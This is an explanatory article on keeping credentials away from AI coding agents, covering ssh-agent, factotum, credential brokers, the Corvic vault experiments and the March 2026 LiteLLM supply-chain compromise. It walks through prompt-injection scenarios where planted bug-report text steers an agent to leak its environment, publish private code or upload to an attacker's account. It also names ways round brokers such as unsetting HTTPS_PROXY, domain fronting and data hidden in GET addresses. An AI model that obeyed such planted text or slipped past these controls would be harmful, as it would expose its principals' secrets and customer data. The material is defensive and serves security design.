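The keychain gives programs possession of passwords by handing them copies. ssh-agent gives programs only the use of private keys, which it applies for them without handing over copies.

Miller says ssh-agent is designed mainly to prevent an attacker who can reach it from copying the keys, but he accepts that the attacker may still be able to use them. The protocol has no authentication of its own, so any program that can open the socket can usually get signatures. The socket is open only to the user's account, but OpenBSD's *ssh-agent* manual page warns that other programs running under that account can easily abuse it.

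Unlike the keychain, ssh-agent has no list of trusted applications and doesn't prompt by default, so an unknown program in a software package could log in to any server that accepts the developer's key.

But the program's access would end when she removed the key from ssh-agent or stopped the program. If the program had copied the key, she would have to remove the matching public key from every server that accepted it.

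However, the damage can outlast an attacker's access to ssh-agent. If he logs in to the shop's web server once, he can add his own public key to the list of accepted keys and then log in without the agent. Any code he uploaded also stays on the server, and he keeps any data he copied.

ssh-agent protects only the copy of the key in its own memory. The file that the developer loaded it from is still on the disk, where a coding agent running under her account can read it, and if the file has no passphrase, the agent then possesses the key. She can avoid this by keeping the key on a smart card or another hardware device. In that case ssh-agent passes requests for signatures to the device and never holds the private key. For keys it does hold, Miller's standard advises blocking debugging tools and memory dumps, since a program that can read ssh-agent's memory can copy them, as Nakagawa did with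 the keychain's master key.

### Forwarding access to another machine

The developer may also need her key while logged in to a remote machine, for example to download the shop's code from GitHub onto a test server. She could copy her private key to the server, but then anyone who broke into the server could steal it.

With agent forwarding, the key stays on her laptop. The server creates its own socket and relays requests through her SSH connection to the laptop's ssh-agent, which returns a signature. The forwarded ssh-agent looks almost the same as a local one to a program on the server.

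This also means she has to trust everyone who controls the server. An administrator there, or an attacker with an administrator's powers, can open the socket and log in elsewhere as her. *SSH agent restriction*, Miller's 2022 article on OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, describes ssh-agent as a frequent target for this reason. The attacker doesn't need to be present when she connects, because he can leave a program on the server that uses a forwarded socket as soon as one appears.

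The 2026 standard therefore says that SSH software should not forward access by default, and that users should not forward it to machines they don't fully trust. Miller thinks it is generally better to avoid forwarding altogether. If the developer only needs to pass through one machine to reach another, `ssh` can route the connection through the first without giving it access to ssh-agent.

The same advice applies to a coding agent running on a rented server. With forwarding, the developer would not have to put her private key on the server, but any program with access to the socket could use the key while she was connected.

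### Limits on each key

`ssh-add` has options that limit what programs can do with a key. One makes ssh-agent require the user's confirmation before each signature. Another sets a lifetime, after which ssh-agent deletes the key from its memory. By default, keys don't expire. The user can also lock ssh-agent with a passphrase, which prevents it from signing with any key until the user unlocks it.

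Miller wrote in 2022 that people seldom used confirmation or lifetimes. He also thought that attackers could get around confirmation fairly easily by sending a request when the user was about to connect somewhere herself. She would be expecting a dialog, and the dialog could not show which server the signature was for or whether the request had come through another machine.

OpenSSH 8.9, released in 2022, added a limit that doesn't depend on her attention. When she loads a key, she can list the servers it may log in to:

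```
ssh-add -h github.com ~/.ssh/id_ed25519
```

To enforce this, ssh-agent has to determine which server each signature is for. Every SSH server has a host key that identifies it, and the server signs the session identifier with that key when a connection opens. `ssh` passes this signature to ssh-agent, which checks it and records which server the session belongs to. When a request to sign a login arrives, ssh-agent uses the session identifier in the data to look up the server, and refuses unless that server is on the key's list. If the request came through a forwarded connection, the data must also contain the server's host key.

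The user can also limit the route. She could allow a key to log in to GitHub from her laptop and through the test server, but not through any other machine. Miller trusts the limits on routes less than those on destinations. An attacker who controls the test server can pass its access to a third machine, and ssh-agent can't detect this. The attacker still can't log in to a server that isn't on the list.

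According to OpenBSD's *ssh-add* manual, keys have no destination limits unless the user sets them. For forwarded connections, the software at both ends also has to support the feature. The limits work only for logins, because other data that developers sign with SSH keys, such as code changes, doesn't name a server. The 2026 standard includes confirmation and lifetimes but not destination limits, which remain an OpenSSH addition. It does require ssh-agent programs to reject a key that comes with a limit they don't recognize, so an older program can't accept the key and ignore the limit.

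Destination limits let ssh-agent decide whether to use a key based on which server the login is for, information the keychain's access list lacks because it only identifies the program requesting the key. If her key is limited to GitHub, text planted in a bug report could not make the coding agent use the key to log in to the shop's web server. The agent could still upload harmful code to any repository the key can change, because ssh-agent does not control what happens after login.

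### Factotum

Factotum, part of Bell Labs' Plan 9 operating system, extends the idea behind ssh-agent to many kinds of login. In *Security in Plan 9*, Cox, Grosse and colleagues (2002) named it after a servant who can act for his master because he holds all the keys.

Plan 9's developers built factotum mainly because every program that logged in to something contained its own authentication code, so fixing a flaw in one protocol meant rebuilding every program that used it. Ten programs that each supported eight protocols would need 80 implementations. Factotum puts all the protocols in one place, and the 2002 version had eight, including SSH's and several that use passwords.

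Cox and colleagues trace a mail program's login by APOP, a protocol in which the mail server and the user share a password but never send it:

1. The mail server sends the mail program a challenge.
2. The mail program tells factotum that it wants to log in to this server by APOP, and factotum looks for a matching key.
3. The mail program passes on the challenge, and factotum computes a response from the challenge and the password.
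4. The mail program sends the response to the server, which has its own factotum check it.

The mail program only carries messages back and forth. With the keychain, Mail receives the password and has to be trusted with it. APOP shows that a password can be protected as well as a private key if the server accepts a response computed from the password instead of the password itself.

#### Keys described by attributes

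In factotum a key is a line of text that contains the secret and a description of where it applies. The shop's mail key might look like this:

```
proto=apop server=mail.shop.example user=orders !password='long random text'
```

An exclamation mark identifies a secret attribute. Programs can list the keys but see only the attributes that aren't secret, much as programs on a Mac can see a keychain item's server and account name. To choose a key, a program sends a query with the attributes it needs, and factotum looks for a key that has all of them. If no key matches, factotum can have a separate program ask the user for the password, so the mail program doesn't see the password even the first time.

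In an APOP login, factotum relies on the mail program to name the server correctly and has no signature from the server to check. The server name in the key is therefore not a destination limit like ssh-agent's.

#### Confirmation and protection from other programs

Cox and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who took over one of the user's programs could log in through factotum without being able to read the keys. For sensitive keys, such as those for bank accounts, they added a `confirm` attribute, which requires the user to approve each use in a separate window that shows the key's public attributes. The shop's developer would see which mailbox a program was trying to open, but not what it would do there.

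"Security in Plan 9" describes no list of trusted programs like the keychain's. It describes a change to Plan 9 that let factotum stop all other programs, including the user's own, from reading its memory, and keep that memory from being written to disk. The paper reports no satisfactory answer to someone restarting the machine with a debugging tool and searching the memory for keys.

#### Secstore

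Factotum keeps its keys only in memory, so it has to reload them when the computer restarts. It gets them from secstore, a server on the network that stores each user's keys in one encrypted file. When factotum starts, it prompts the user for her secstore password, fetches the file and loads every key in it. After that, it prompts her only when a program needs a key that factotum doesn't have or one that requires confirmation.

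Like the keychain, secstore needs only a single unlock, but it keeps the file on a well-protected server, where a thief has less chance of copying it and guessing its password. The server releases the file only after a login designed so that someone listening on the network can't test guesses. It can also require a code from a hardware token. Once the user is logged in, secstore gives the keys no further protection, because factotum already has them all.

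### The designs side by side

| Part | File-based keychain | ssh-agent | Factotum with secstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single unlock | The login password opens every item | The user loads keys from files, which may have different passphrases | The secstore password loads every key |
| Rule for each secret | Which programs may use it | Optional: which servers it may log in to | Attributes for finding the right key |
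| Prompt | When an unlisted program asks | Optional, for each use | Optional, for each use |
| Lock | Closes all items | Stops all signing, and single keys can expire | The user can delete keys from memory |
| What the program gets | The password itself, or a private key's signature | A signature | A response to a challenge, or sometimes the password |

If a key in ssh-agent or factotum is set to require confirmation, the user has to approve every use, whichever program makes the request. Neither has the "Always Allow" button found in Apple's keychain, so a forgotten approval can't remain in force. But a busy coding agent would soon produce so many prompts that people would stop reading them.

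### Why API keys don't fit

ssh-agent and factotum can keep a secret because the service accepts proof that someone has it. An ordinary API key is a bearer credential, so some program has to put the key itself into the request and send it. If ssh-agent held the payments key, it would have nothing useful to sign, because the payments company doesn't check signatures.

Services that expected a plain password posed the same problem for factotum. Cox and colleagues made an exception for keys marked `proto=pass`, so that factotum gives the user name and password to a program that asks for them. The program then has a copy, much as it would with the keychain.

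So ssh-agent covers only part of the shop's work. The coding agent can upload its fix to GitHub with a private key it never sees, but it needs the token to open the pull request through GitHub's API. The payments key and the email token can't be used this way. To keep them from the agent, another program would have to add them to each request after it leaves the agent, or the services would have to start accepting signatures.

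## Brokers that add the key after a request leaves the agent

A payments company that accepts only an API key has to receive the key, but the key doesn't have to come from the agent. A credential broker is a separate process that holds the agent's credentials. The agent sends its request without the real key, and the broker adds the key before passing the request on. This step, called credential injection, lets the agent use a bearer credential without holding it.

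Infisical, whose software stores secrets and delivers them to other programs, launched one such broker, Agent Vault, in April 2026. According to the launch post, *Agent Vault*, the company first assumed that its usual methods would suit agents too, but changed its mind because agents are less predictable than ordinary programs.

### One request through a broker

Suppose the checkout bug affected one customer's order, and the shop's coding agent needs to look up the order. The developer has given her payments key to a broker. The agent's environment contains only a placeholder, a made-up string.

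1. The agent writes an ordinary request for order 4417 and puts the placeholder where the key would go.
2. The request reaches the broker, which identifies the agent by a token that works only with the broker.
3. The broker finds the rule for the payments key and checks the request's destination against it. Stricter brokers also check the path and the method (GET to read something, POST to create or change something).
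4. If everything matches, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request to the payments company over its own encrypted connection.
5. The company replies as usual. Some brokers search the reply for the key and remove it before passing the rest to the agent.

The request changes in only one place:

```
agent to broker:     GET https://api.payments.example/orders/4417
                     Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER

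broker to company:   GET https://api.payments.example/orders/4417
                     Authorization: Bearer (the real key)
```

fnox, an open-source tool for developers' own machines, works almost exactly like this. It inserts the key only if the domain, the method, the path and the position of the placeholder all match a rule.

Other brokers don't use a placeholder. The agent may name a connector, the broker's record of a service and its key, or it may send a request with no credential and let the broker choose one based on the destination. Placeholders are convenient because many command-line tools read a key from an environment variable.

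If the stranger's bug report gets the agent to post its environment variables, the placeholder is useless to him. But those variables may also include the agent's token for the broker, since Agent Vault and fnox both put the token in the same variable as the broker's address. Anyone who had the token and could reach the broker could make requests with the payments key. Infisical therefore recommends running its newer broker on a private network where only the agents' machines can connect to it.

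### Reading an encrypted request

Web services use TLS, which encrypts a request from the client to the service. An ordinary proxy forwards the encrypted data without being able to read it, so it can't insert a key.

Agent Vault solves this with its own certificate authority, which the developer configures the agent's environment to trust. When the agent connects to the payments company, the broker presents itself as the company, and the agent's software accepts it. The broker decrypts the request, removes any credential the agent attached and adds the right one. It then opens a second TLS connection to the real company and checks its certificate as usual. An attacker intercepting traffic would do much the same, but here the owner has agreed to it. Someone who stole the authority's private key could impersonate other sites to the agent, so Infisical protects it as carefully as the credentials.

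Infisical considered building a broker for MCP alone, but agents also use command-line tools, code libraries and direct API calls. These usually end in an HTTPS request, so a broker at that level covers them without changes to the tools.

An agent can instead send requests directly to the broker. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, uses this approach for calls to AI models. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents*, the agent sends these calls to `https://inference.local`, and OpenShell removes any credential in them and adds the configured one. The agent's software must be set up to use the broker's address, which interception doesn't require.

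### Closing the other ways out

The usual way to send an agent's traffic through a broker is to set `HTTPS_PROXY`, an environment variable that specifies which proxy a program should use. Programs can ignore it, and the agent can unset it. Infisical therefore tells users to block all other outbound traffic, so the broker is the only machine the agent can reach.

An agent that bypassed the broker would still not have the payments key, and the payments company would reject its placeholder. But the broker could not apply its rules to the agent's requests or log them, so the agent could send customer records anywhere and use any real credential it found.

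*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a proposal submitted to the body that sets internet standards, describes an agent that takes a key from a configuration file or another program's memory and calls the service directly. Companies already face a similar problem with products that monitor employees' use of cloud services. Hartman concludes from those products that blocking direct routes in the network works better than relying on each program to cooperate. Hartman also recommends searching the services' logs for calls missing from the broker's records.

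A broker is therefore of limited use if the agent runs beside it under the developer's account. The agent could still run `gh` with the token in her keychain, or read a login from a plain file. Hartman says the risk remains on shared development machines without container isolation.

Putting the agent in a sandbox removes most of these other routes. Docker's *Manage credentials* says that in its sandboxes, the broker runs on the host computer and the agent sees only a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`. *Credentials*, a guide to the same sandboxes, recommends keeping the real keys in the operating system's keychain, which then supplies them to the broker instead of the agent. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* recommends running the broker on a separate machine in production, which isolates the keys more strongly from the code the agent runs.

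### From a list of programs to a list of requests

For each item, the Mac keychain considers which program is asking and whether the keychain is unlocked. A broker sees the request itself, so its rule can name destinations and actions instead of programs:

```
decision = f(credential, agent, destination, method, path)
```

A broker can use the address to distinguish two requests that the keychain treats the same. To open a pull request through GitHub's API, the agent sends a POST request to an address ending in `/pulls`. If the stranger's text leads the agent to publish private code as a comment on the bug report, that POST request goes to an address ending in `/comments`. A rule that allows POST requests only to the `/pulls` address would block the comment, even though the token permits both.

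A broker can also let the agent look up orders but not issue refunds, a rule that the keychain and 1Password could not enforce. The *Policy Reference* for agentsh, another agent sandbox, gives a similar sample rule, which lets an agent read the issues in one organisation's GitHub repositories and blocks everything else.

Such a rule still applies the same way regardless of who wanted the request. If the checkout repository is public, the agent could put the private code in the pull request, and the rule would allow it.

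#### Rules about destinations

Agent Vault matches requests by host and, optionally, by path. By default, it forwards requests to unlisted hosts without adding a credential. This keeps the payments key from reaching the wrong host, but an agent can still send customer data there unless an administrator turns on a strict mode that rejects requests to unlisted hosts.

Like the keychain, OpenShell checks which program is making the request, but it also checks where the request is going. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the sandbox's network policy must allow the program to contact the destination, and the credential's own record must include the destination's host, port and path. NVIDIA's example is a GitHub token that works only at `github.com` and `api.github.com`. If the agent sends the token's placeholder to `uploads.example.com`, OpenShell rejects the request and records a security finding,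 even if the network policy allows the sandbox to reach that host. OpenShell also rejects requests with unknown or expired placeholders.

The second condition was added later. An earlier version of NVIDIA's documentation, *Providers v2*, stated that a credential's listed destinations did "not yet restrict which outbound requests can receive credential injection". A sandbox whose policy allowed an untrustworthy host could therefore have sent that host a real token.

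According to NVIDIA's technical documentation, the agent's environment variables contain placeholders, and its process never receives the real keys. NVIDIA's promotional material is less clear. It says that the agent "receives the credentials as environment variables", which could mean the real keys.

#### Rules about actions

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype with narrower rules. The paper argues that a general proxy still leaves an agent too free to redirect requests or change their contents. In CapSeal, the agent first asks for a capability, a handle for one kind of action. The broker checks the request against its policy and can require extra approval before issuing the handle.

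Each grant can specify a method, a host, a path and the permitted structure of the message. In the shop, a grant for order lookups would not allow refunds, and a grant for refunds could exclude messages with unexpected fields. The handle works only within one session, and it can have an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. Sequence numbers and timestamps prevent anyone from replaying an earlier request.

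For SSH, CapSeal's broker logs in and runs the command itself, then returns a limited amount of output. A grant fixes the server, the user, the form of the command and the number of arguments. The broker also compares the server's host key with the expected one. Jin and colleagues chose to have the broker run the command, rather than use an ssh-agent that signs on request, because they thought limits on forwarding were hard to enforce.

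Their tests strongly support the claim about disclosure. When prompts tried to extract an HTTP API key, two comparison systems that gave the secret to the agent leaked it every time, and CapSeal never did. The tests provide much weaker evidence about misuse. The researchers also tried to get each system to use a credential at the wrong host or path, or for a forbidden SSH command. No attempt succeeded against any system, including the two without a broker, so this doesn't show that narrow grants helped. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical HTTP request to a server on the same machine.

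#### Separating the decision from the key

Hartman's draft splits the broker into two parts. The first decides whether to allow a request and never handles a key. The second supplies credentials, and acts only on a signed decision from the first. An attacker who took over the first part would not get the keys, and one who took over the second could not approve requests.

The agent submits a signed request that names the service, action and resource and gives a reason. The component that approves or denies the request must ignore the reason, because a fooled agent could write a convincing one. The reason is logged for later investigators. Low-risk requests pass automatically, moderate-risk ones go to a person, and destructive ones also require that person to provide a second proof of identity. If the log stops working, the broker issues nothing.

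The draft rates a proxy that inserts the key as the safest of three models, and notes that it works with any API. But the proxy adds a network hop to every request, and the agent stops working if the proxy fails. The proxy must also handle each service's request format. For these reasons, Hartman prefers to give the agent a short-lived token wherever the service can issue one, and keeps the proxy as a fallback. His main design therefore lets the agent hold a credential for seconds or minutes. The draft is an individual submission, not a standard, and its stated expiry date was 30 September 2026.

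### Brokers for hosted agents

Companies that host other people's agents now offer credential injection as part of the service. In Cloudflare's example of the risk without it, a developer puts a GitHub token in the URL the sandbox uses to download a repository, and the download tool saves that URL in a settings file. A package that the project's tests load then reads the token from that file. Cloudflare's remedy is an outbound handler, a small program that the developer runs outside the sandbox to add the credential to requests as they leave. If the developer replaces the token in the handler, every later request uses the new one.

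Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosted agents, keeps credentials in vaults, typically one for each of a developer's customers. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, each credential for an MCP server works with only one server address, which nobody can change afterwards. The developer can replace a secret but can't read it back. Pluto Security, which reviewed the service, considers vaults the service's strongest security feature and notes that the agent can't even list their contents.

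Anthropic later extended the vaults to command-line tools. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a developer registers a key with the name of an environment variable and the domains it may be sent to, and the sandbox holds only a placeholder for the key. Developers who run their own sandboxes can do the same with their own proxy.

Anyone with an API key for an Anthropic workspace can attach that workspace's vaults to a new session. Someone who stole such a key could not read the shop's payments key, but might be able to start an agent that uses it.

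OpenAI warns that code written by an agent in its hosted sandboxes can read ordinary environment variables, and recommends "vault credentials" to keep secrets outside the sandbox. These sandboxes allow all outbound traffic unless the developer restricts it to a list of up to 100 exact host names. If a developer uses the vault but doesn't restrict traffic, her key is protected, but code in the sandbox could still send her customers' data to any host. OpenAI says containers in its separate hosted shell have no outbound access until an administrator and the developer both allow it.

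| Design | Where the real key is | What the agent has | What the broker checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Vault | The broker's encrypted store | A token for the broker | Host, optionally path |
| OpenShell | OpenShell's gateway | A placeholder | Program, host, port, path |
| CapSeal | A local broker | A handle for one kind of action | Method, host, path, message structure |
| Hartman's draft, as a proxy | A vault that only the supplying part can reach | A session token | Agent, service, action, scope |
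| Anthropic's vaults | Anthropic's servers | A placeholder, or nothing for MCP | Domain or MCP server address |
| Cloudflare's handler | The developer's program outside the sandbox | Nothing | Whatever the developer programs |

### The Corvic experiments

Most claims about brokers come from documentation, but Kenney and colleagues tested one in use, the Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. All five work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault. The agent's code gets a list of connector names, and the vault adds each connector's credential to requests for that connector's own host.

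They ran Python code in the product's sandbox. Before each of 16 probes, they wrote down what a secure system should do. One experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and the other used one for GitHub.

The probes needed two kinds of control. One was a positive control, a request that had to succeed, because if the sandbox had no network access, no key could leak and the vault would appear to pass. The test code asked GitHub for the details of the logged-in user without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned them, so the vault must have added the token.

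The negative controls tested whether the token went anywhere else. Three public echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no authorization header from the connector and nothing that looked like a token. OpenAI's API, which requires a key, reported that the request had none, even with the GitHub connector attached.

Other probes searched the sandbox itself. None of its 20 environment variables had a suspicious name or a value that looked like a credential. The system file that records a process's environment was readable but held no secret. The researchers looked for credential files in 12 places where programs often store them and found none. They also inspected a request to GitHub before sending it and found no authorization header, so the vault must add it later. Two internal addresses from which cloud servers can often obtain credentials did not respond within six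 seconds.

All 16 probes had the expected security outcome. Five covered injection for the right host, and one covered whether the authorised connector worked. Two probes each covered environment variables, files, other websites, whether the credential was visible, and the cloud addresses.

The FRED connector, however, failed because FRED requires its key as a parameter in the web address, and the vault was set up to send it in an authorization header. FRED returned an error saying that the key was missing. No secret leaked, so Kenney and colleagues recorded this as a functional failure and kept it out of the security score.

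They also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of one to five. The scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements:

| Threat | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 | 84% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 | 52% |
| Credential sent to another site | 20 | 4 | 80% |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 | 80% |
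| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 | 60% |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 | 33% |

The over-privileged connector's score fell by the smallest proportion and remained the highest. Kenney and colleagues point out that moving a token into a vault does not narrow its scope. Rules about methods and paths could lower the connector's score by blocking dangerous requests at the broker, but these experiments tested only which hosts received the credential.

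The prompt injection score fell by about half because an attacker can no longer use injection to steal the key, but can still use it to direct the agent's actions. This claim is also the least tested. The researchers ran fixed probes rather than testing an agent under attack, and they say the most valuable next step is a standard test of injected agents.

The tests did not cover chains of redirects, attacks that change where a host name leads, the capture of renewed OAuth tokens, MCP sessions, browser tools or a hostile service at an approved address. They also did not verify the vault's encryption, the separation between customers or the completeness of its logs. Because the tests used only 16 chosen probes and no repeated trials, the results show that the basic mechanism worked on that day, but not how often it might fail.

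### Echoed keys and redirects

A service can put the key in the agent's context by sending it back, for example in an error message that quotes the rejected key. Step 5 of the payments request is meant to prevent this. fnox replaces any real secret it finds in a reply, and CapSeal also removes credentials from responses. OpenShell does not alter the content of replies, so its protection depends on approving only services that don't echo keys.

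A search for the exact key can also miss an altered copy. When an API takes its key in the web address, fnox looks for both the plain key and the encoded form that addresses use. The search might still miss the key if a service returned it in some other encoding.

Redirects create a similar risk. A service can tell the client to repeat its request at a different address, and if the key goes along, whoever runs that address gets it. According to Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model*, the shell adds the credential to the original request but not to a redirected one, even if the redirect leads back to the same host. Agent Vault does not let the destination change after the connection opens. In OpenAI's restricted mode, a redirect fails unless the developer has listed the new host separately.

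Keys in web addresses are harder to contain because addresses often end up in server logs and redirects. fnox's advice is to send the key in a header whenever the API accepts it there. FRED's API does not accept keys in headers, as the Corvic experiment showed.

### Allowed hosts that accept uploads

The shop's agent has to reach GitHub to do its job, and anyone can open an account there. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` also allows all the user content on it, which gives an agent a way to send data out. A stranger could put a token for his own GitHub account in the bug report and tell the agent to use it to upload the shop's private code. A rule that checks only the host would allow the upload.

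Agent Vault removes the agent's own credentials, so the upload would go out with the developer's token, which normally has no access to the stranger's private repositories. CapSeal rejects requests in which the agent supplies its own authorization header. Neither measure stops the agent from posting the code in a public comment with the developer's token, so she also needs rules about paths.

Some users can limit the agent to reading. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for the cloud version of Codex that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally change nothing. This suits an agent that only looks things up, but it would prevent the shop's agent from opening its pull request through the API. An agent could also still send out a small amount of data in the address of a GET request.

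Docker also mentions domain fronting, in which a client hides its real destination behind an allowed domain on the same infrastructure. Filters that can't read the encrypted request may miss this, but a broker that decrypts the request can check the host named inside.

### Protocols and programs that don't fit

A broker can replace a placeholder only in a request it can parse. OpenShell can replace placeholders in headers and web addresses and, if the user turns it on, in request bodies and some live connections. It can't insert a credential into an encrypted connection that it must forward without decrypting, or into one that doesn't use HTTP. If the shop's mail program logs in to its server through a traditional mail protocol, OpenShell can't supply the password. The developer would have to use an email service with a web API, or a broker built for that protocol, as CapSeal's broker is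 built for SSH.

Replacing a placeholder with the real key isn't enough for some web services. Amazon's cloud requires a signature calculated over each request, and a signature made with the placeholder would be wrong. OpenShell signs those requests again with the real credentials before sending them.

Docker's broker adds credentials only to HTTPS requests. According to Docker, it forwards unencrypted HTTP requests without adding credentials or removing any that the agent supplied.

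Some programs don't work with a placeholder. In April, laitingsheng (2026), a contributor to OpenShell, proposed an optional setting that would put the real value in the agent's environment. The proposal cites Slack's software, which checks a token's format before using it, and programs that use a secret in their own calculations. agentsh partly addresses the format checks because it can generate a fake GitHub token in the same format as a real one, but calculations with a fake secret would still give the wrong result. Docker also makes an exception for OAuth logins and sends the real token into the sandbox, which its documentation says reduces isolation.

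### Keeping the rules up to date

Someone has to tell the broker where each service expects its key, which hosts the service uses and which actions the agent needs. The FRED failure came from one wrong setting of this kind. Infisical's newer broker, Agent Proxy, has ready-made settings for more than 30 common services, including GitHub and Slack. Users still have to write rules for less common services, such as the shop's own accounting system. Even with a ready-made setting, they have to decide whether the agent should be allowed to issue refunds.

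Broad rules are easier to maintain but protect less. fnox lets one rule cover a group of subdomains, but warns that the real key will go to any matching host. Users can list the active rules without revealing the secrets.

Path rules also work poorly with some APIs. One of GitHub's APIs, for instance, receives requests for many actions at a single address, with the action described in the message, so a rule about methods and paths can't tell them apart. OpenShell's rules can name the operation inside such a message, but the developer then has to know which operations her tools use and update the rule when a new version of a tool uses different ones.

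## Unlocking a vault with nobody present, and the LiteLLM compromise

A broker that adds keys to an agent's requests must be able to decrypt those keys at any hour. The developer's keychain unlocks when she logs in, but a server may restart overnight with nobody there to type a password. Companies usually keep such keys in a vault, a server program that stores encrypted secrets and supplies them to other programs over a network.

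Suppose the shop's developer moves her agent to a rented server, where it watches for failed orders overnight, and puts the shop's keys in a vault on a second server. The vault has to open without her and identify the agent before giving it any keys.

### Opening the vault without a password

A vault encrypts its secrets with a master key. If that key were stored in readable form on the same disk, anyone who copied the disk could decrypt the secrets, so the key has to come from somewhere else.

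Most cloud providers offer a key service that can unlock a vault with nobody present. The vault stores its master key encrypted and, when it starts, sends it to the service to decrypt. The service keeps its own key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. A company can also connect its vault directly to such a device. Either way, someone who copies the vault's disk can't decrypt it with the copy alone. But an attacker who controls the vault's server can send the same request to the key service, or read the master key from memory, as Nakagawa did with the keychain's master key.

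Several operators can instead hold shares of the master key. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a line or curve. In the simplest case, any two of three operators can open the vault. The secret is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each operator gets one point on the line:

```
secret = 7         line: y = 7 + 4x
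shares:  (1, 11)   (2, 15)   (3, 19)
```

Any two points determine the line, so two operators can work out that it crosses the axis at 7, but one operator can't because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single share gives no hint of the secret.) To require three operators, the method uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. HashiCorp Vault, a widely used vault program, by default makes five shares and requires any three to unlock the vault.

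Requiring shares from three people protects the vault against a single dishonest or deceived operator, which the keychain's one password can't do. But after a restart at night, every agent has to wait until three people have entered their shares. A business that runs agents overnight will usually prefer the key service.

The key service then has to check that the request comes from the vault. In a cloud, the provider started the server, so it can confirm which server sent the request. This machine identity replaces the typed password, and nobody has to store a secret on the server to prove that identity.

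### The first secret

The agent also needs a way to identify itself to the vault. If it uses a token, someone has to put that token on the agent's server, where malware can read it. The developer would then have replaced several readable keys with one readable token that fetches them all. The agent can't fetch the token from the vault, because it needs the token to log in. Engineers call this the first-secret problem, or "secret zero".

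Hartman's draft solves it with SPIRE, open-source software that gives programs an identity after checking both the machine and the process. Combined with a vault that opens through a key service, a start-up in the shop would go like this:

1. The cloud provider starts the vault's server. The vault sends its encrypted master key to the key service, which checks the server's identity and returns the decrypted key.
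2. The provider starts the agent's server. A SPIRE helper program there obtains proof from the provider of which server it is running on, and SPIRE's central server checks it.
3. The agent runtime starts and asks the helper for an identity. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking and compares it with a description that the developer registered earlier.
4. If they match, the runtime receives a certificate that names the user and the session. By default it lasts an hour. The runtime can't renew it and has to pass the checks again to get another.
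5. The runtime signs a request to look up failed orders and sends it to the broker, which approves it and fetches the payments key from the vault.
6. The broker adds the key to the request and sends it to the payments company.

Neither disk held a readable secret at boot. The whole chain depends on the provider's record of which servers it started, so anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account could start a server with the same identity.

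Machine identity also has a weakness on the server itself, because cloud servers commonly supply credentials at an internal address to any program that requests them, including malware. Step 3 limits access to one process but, like the keychain's checks, doesn't stop a malicious library inside that process or a prompt injection.

### Locking a vault that has to stay open

An operator can close, or "seal", HashiCorp Vault with a command that makes the program discard its master key from memory. It then refuses all requests for secrets until someone opens it again. This is much like locking a keychain, but it stops every agent in the business at once, so operators keep it for emergencies. If the vault opens through a key service, a restart could open it again, so an operator who wants it to stay closed also has to withdraw its permission to use that service. Sealing doesn't affect stolen copies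 of secrets, which the developer still has to cancel with the services that issued them.

For most incidents, revoking one agent's access is a better response. Hartman's broker records every token it issues as a lease, with an owner and an end date, and can cancel a suspicious agent's leases while other agents keep working. But a service that has cached its decision to accept a token may keep accepting it for a while. Hartman calls this delay unavoidable for tokens that agents hold themselves, and relies mainly on very short token lifetimes to limit it.

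The draft also has the operator plant canary credentials, which are fake entries that no legitimate program has reason to use. Any access to one raises an alarm and ends the session. The alarm provides some of the evidence of a break-in that Saltzer and Schroeder found computers lacked.

Parts of the system will also fail without an attack. If the vault or the policy check stops working, Hartman's broker issues no credentials. If only the approval service fails, low-risk requests continue. In an emergency, two people acting together can bypass the policy check. The bypass is logged and limited to 30 minutes by default. Hartman includes this option because staff under pressure otherwise tend to create undocumented ways around the broker.

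The developer can also use separate vaults for separate tasks, so she can seal the one holding the payments key while the coding agent keeps using GitHub. How much this helps depends on how thieves reach stored keys.

### The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs use models from many AI companies through one interface. A business gives the gateway its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and the business's programs log in only to the gateway.

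Attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when the attackers compromised Trivy. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up a malicious copy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain that all the build steps shared one environment and that its variables held the long-lived keys for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read those keys, even though it didn't need them.

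On 24 March the attackers used the stolen access to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the main site for distributing Python packages. They did not change LiteLLM's public code.

FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM, discovered the attack by accident. A plug-in that connects an AI coding editor to outside tools had installed LiteLLM as a component. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that version 1.82.8 ran its malicious code whenever any Python program started. That code started another Python program, which ran the code again, and the multiplying processes crashed the machine. Without this bug in the malware, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

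The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables and configuration files. It also queried the internal addresses that supply cloud credentials. On servers running Kubernetes, which manages large groups of containers, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and install a back door on each machine. It encrypted what it found and sent the data to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

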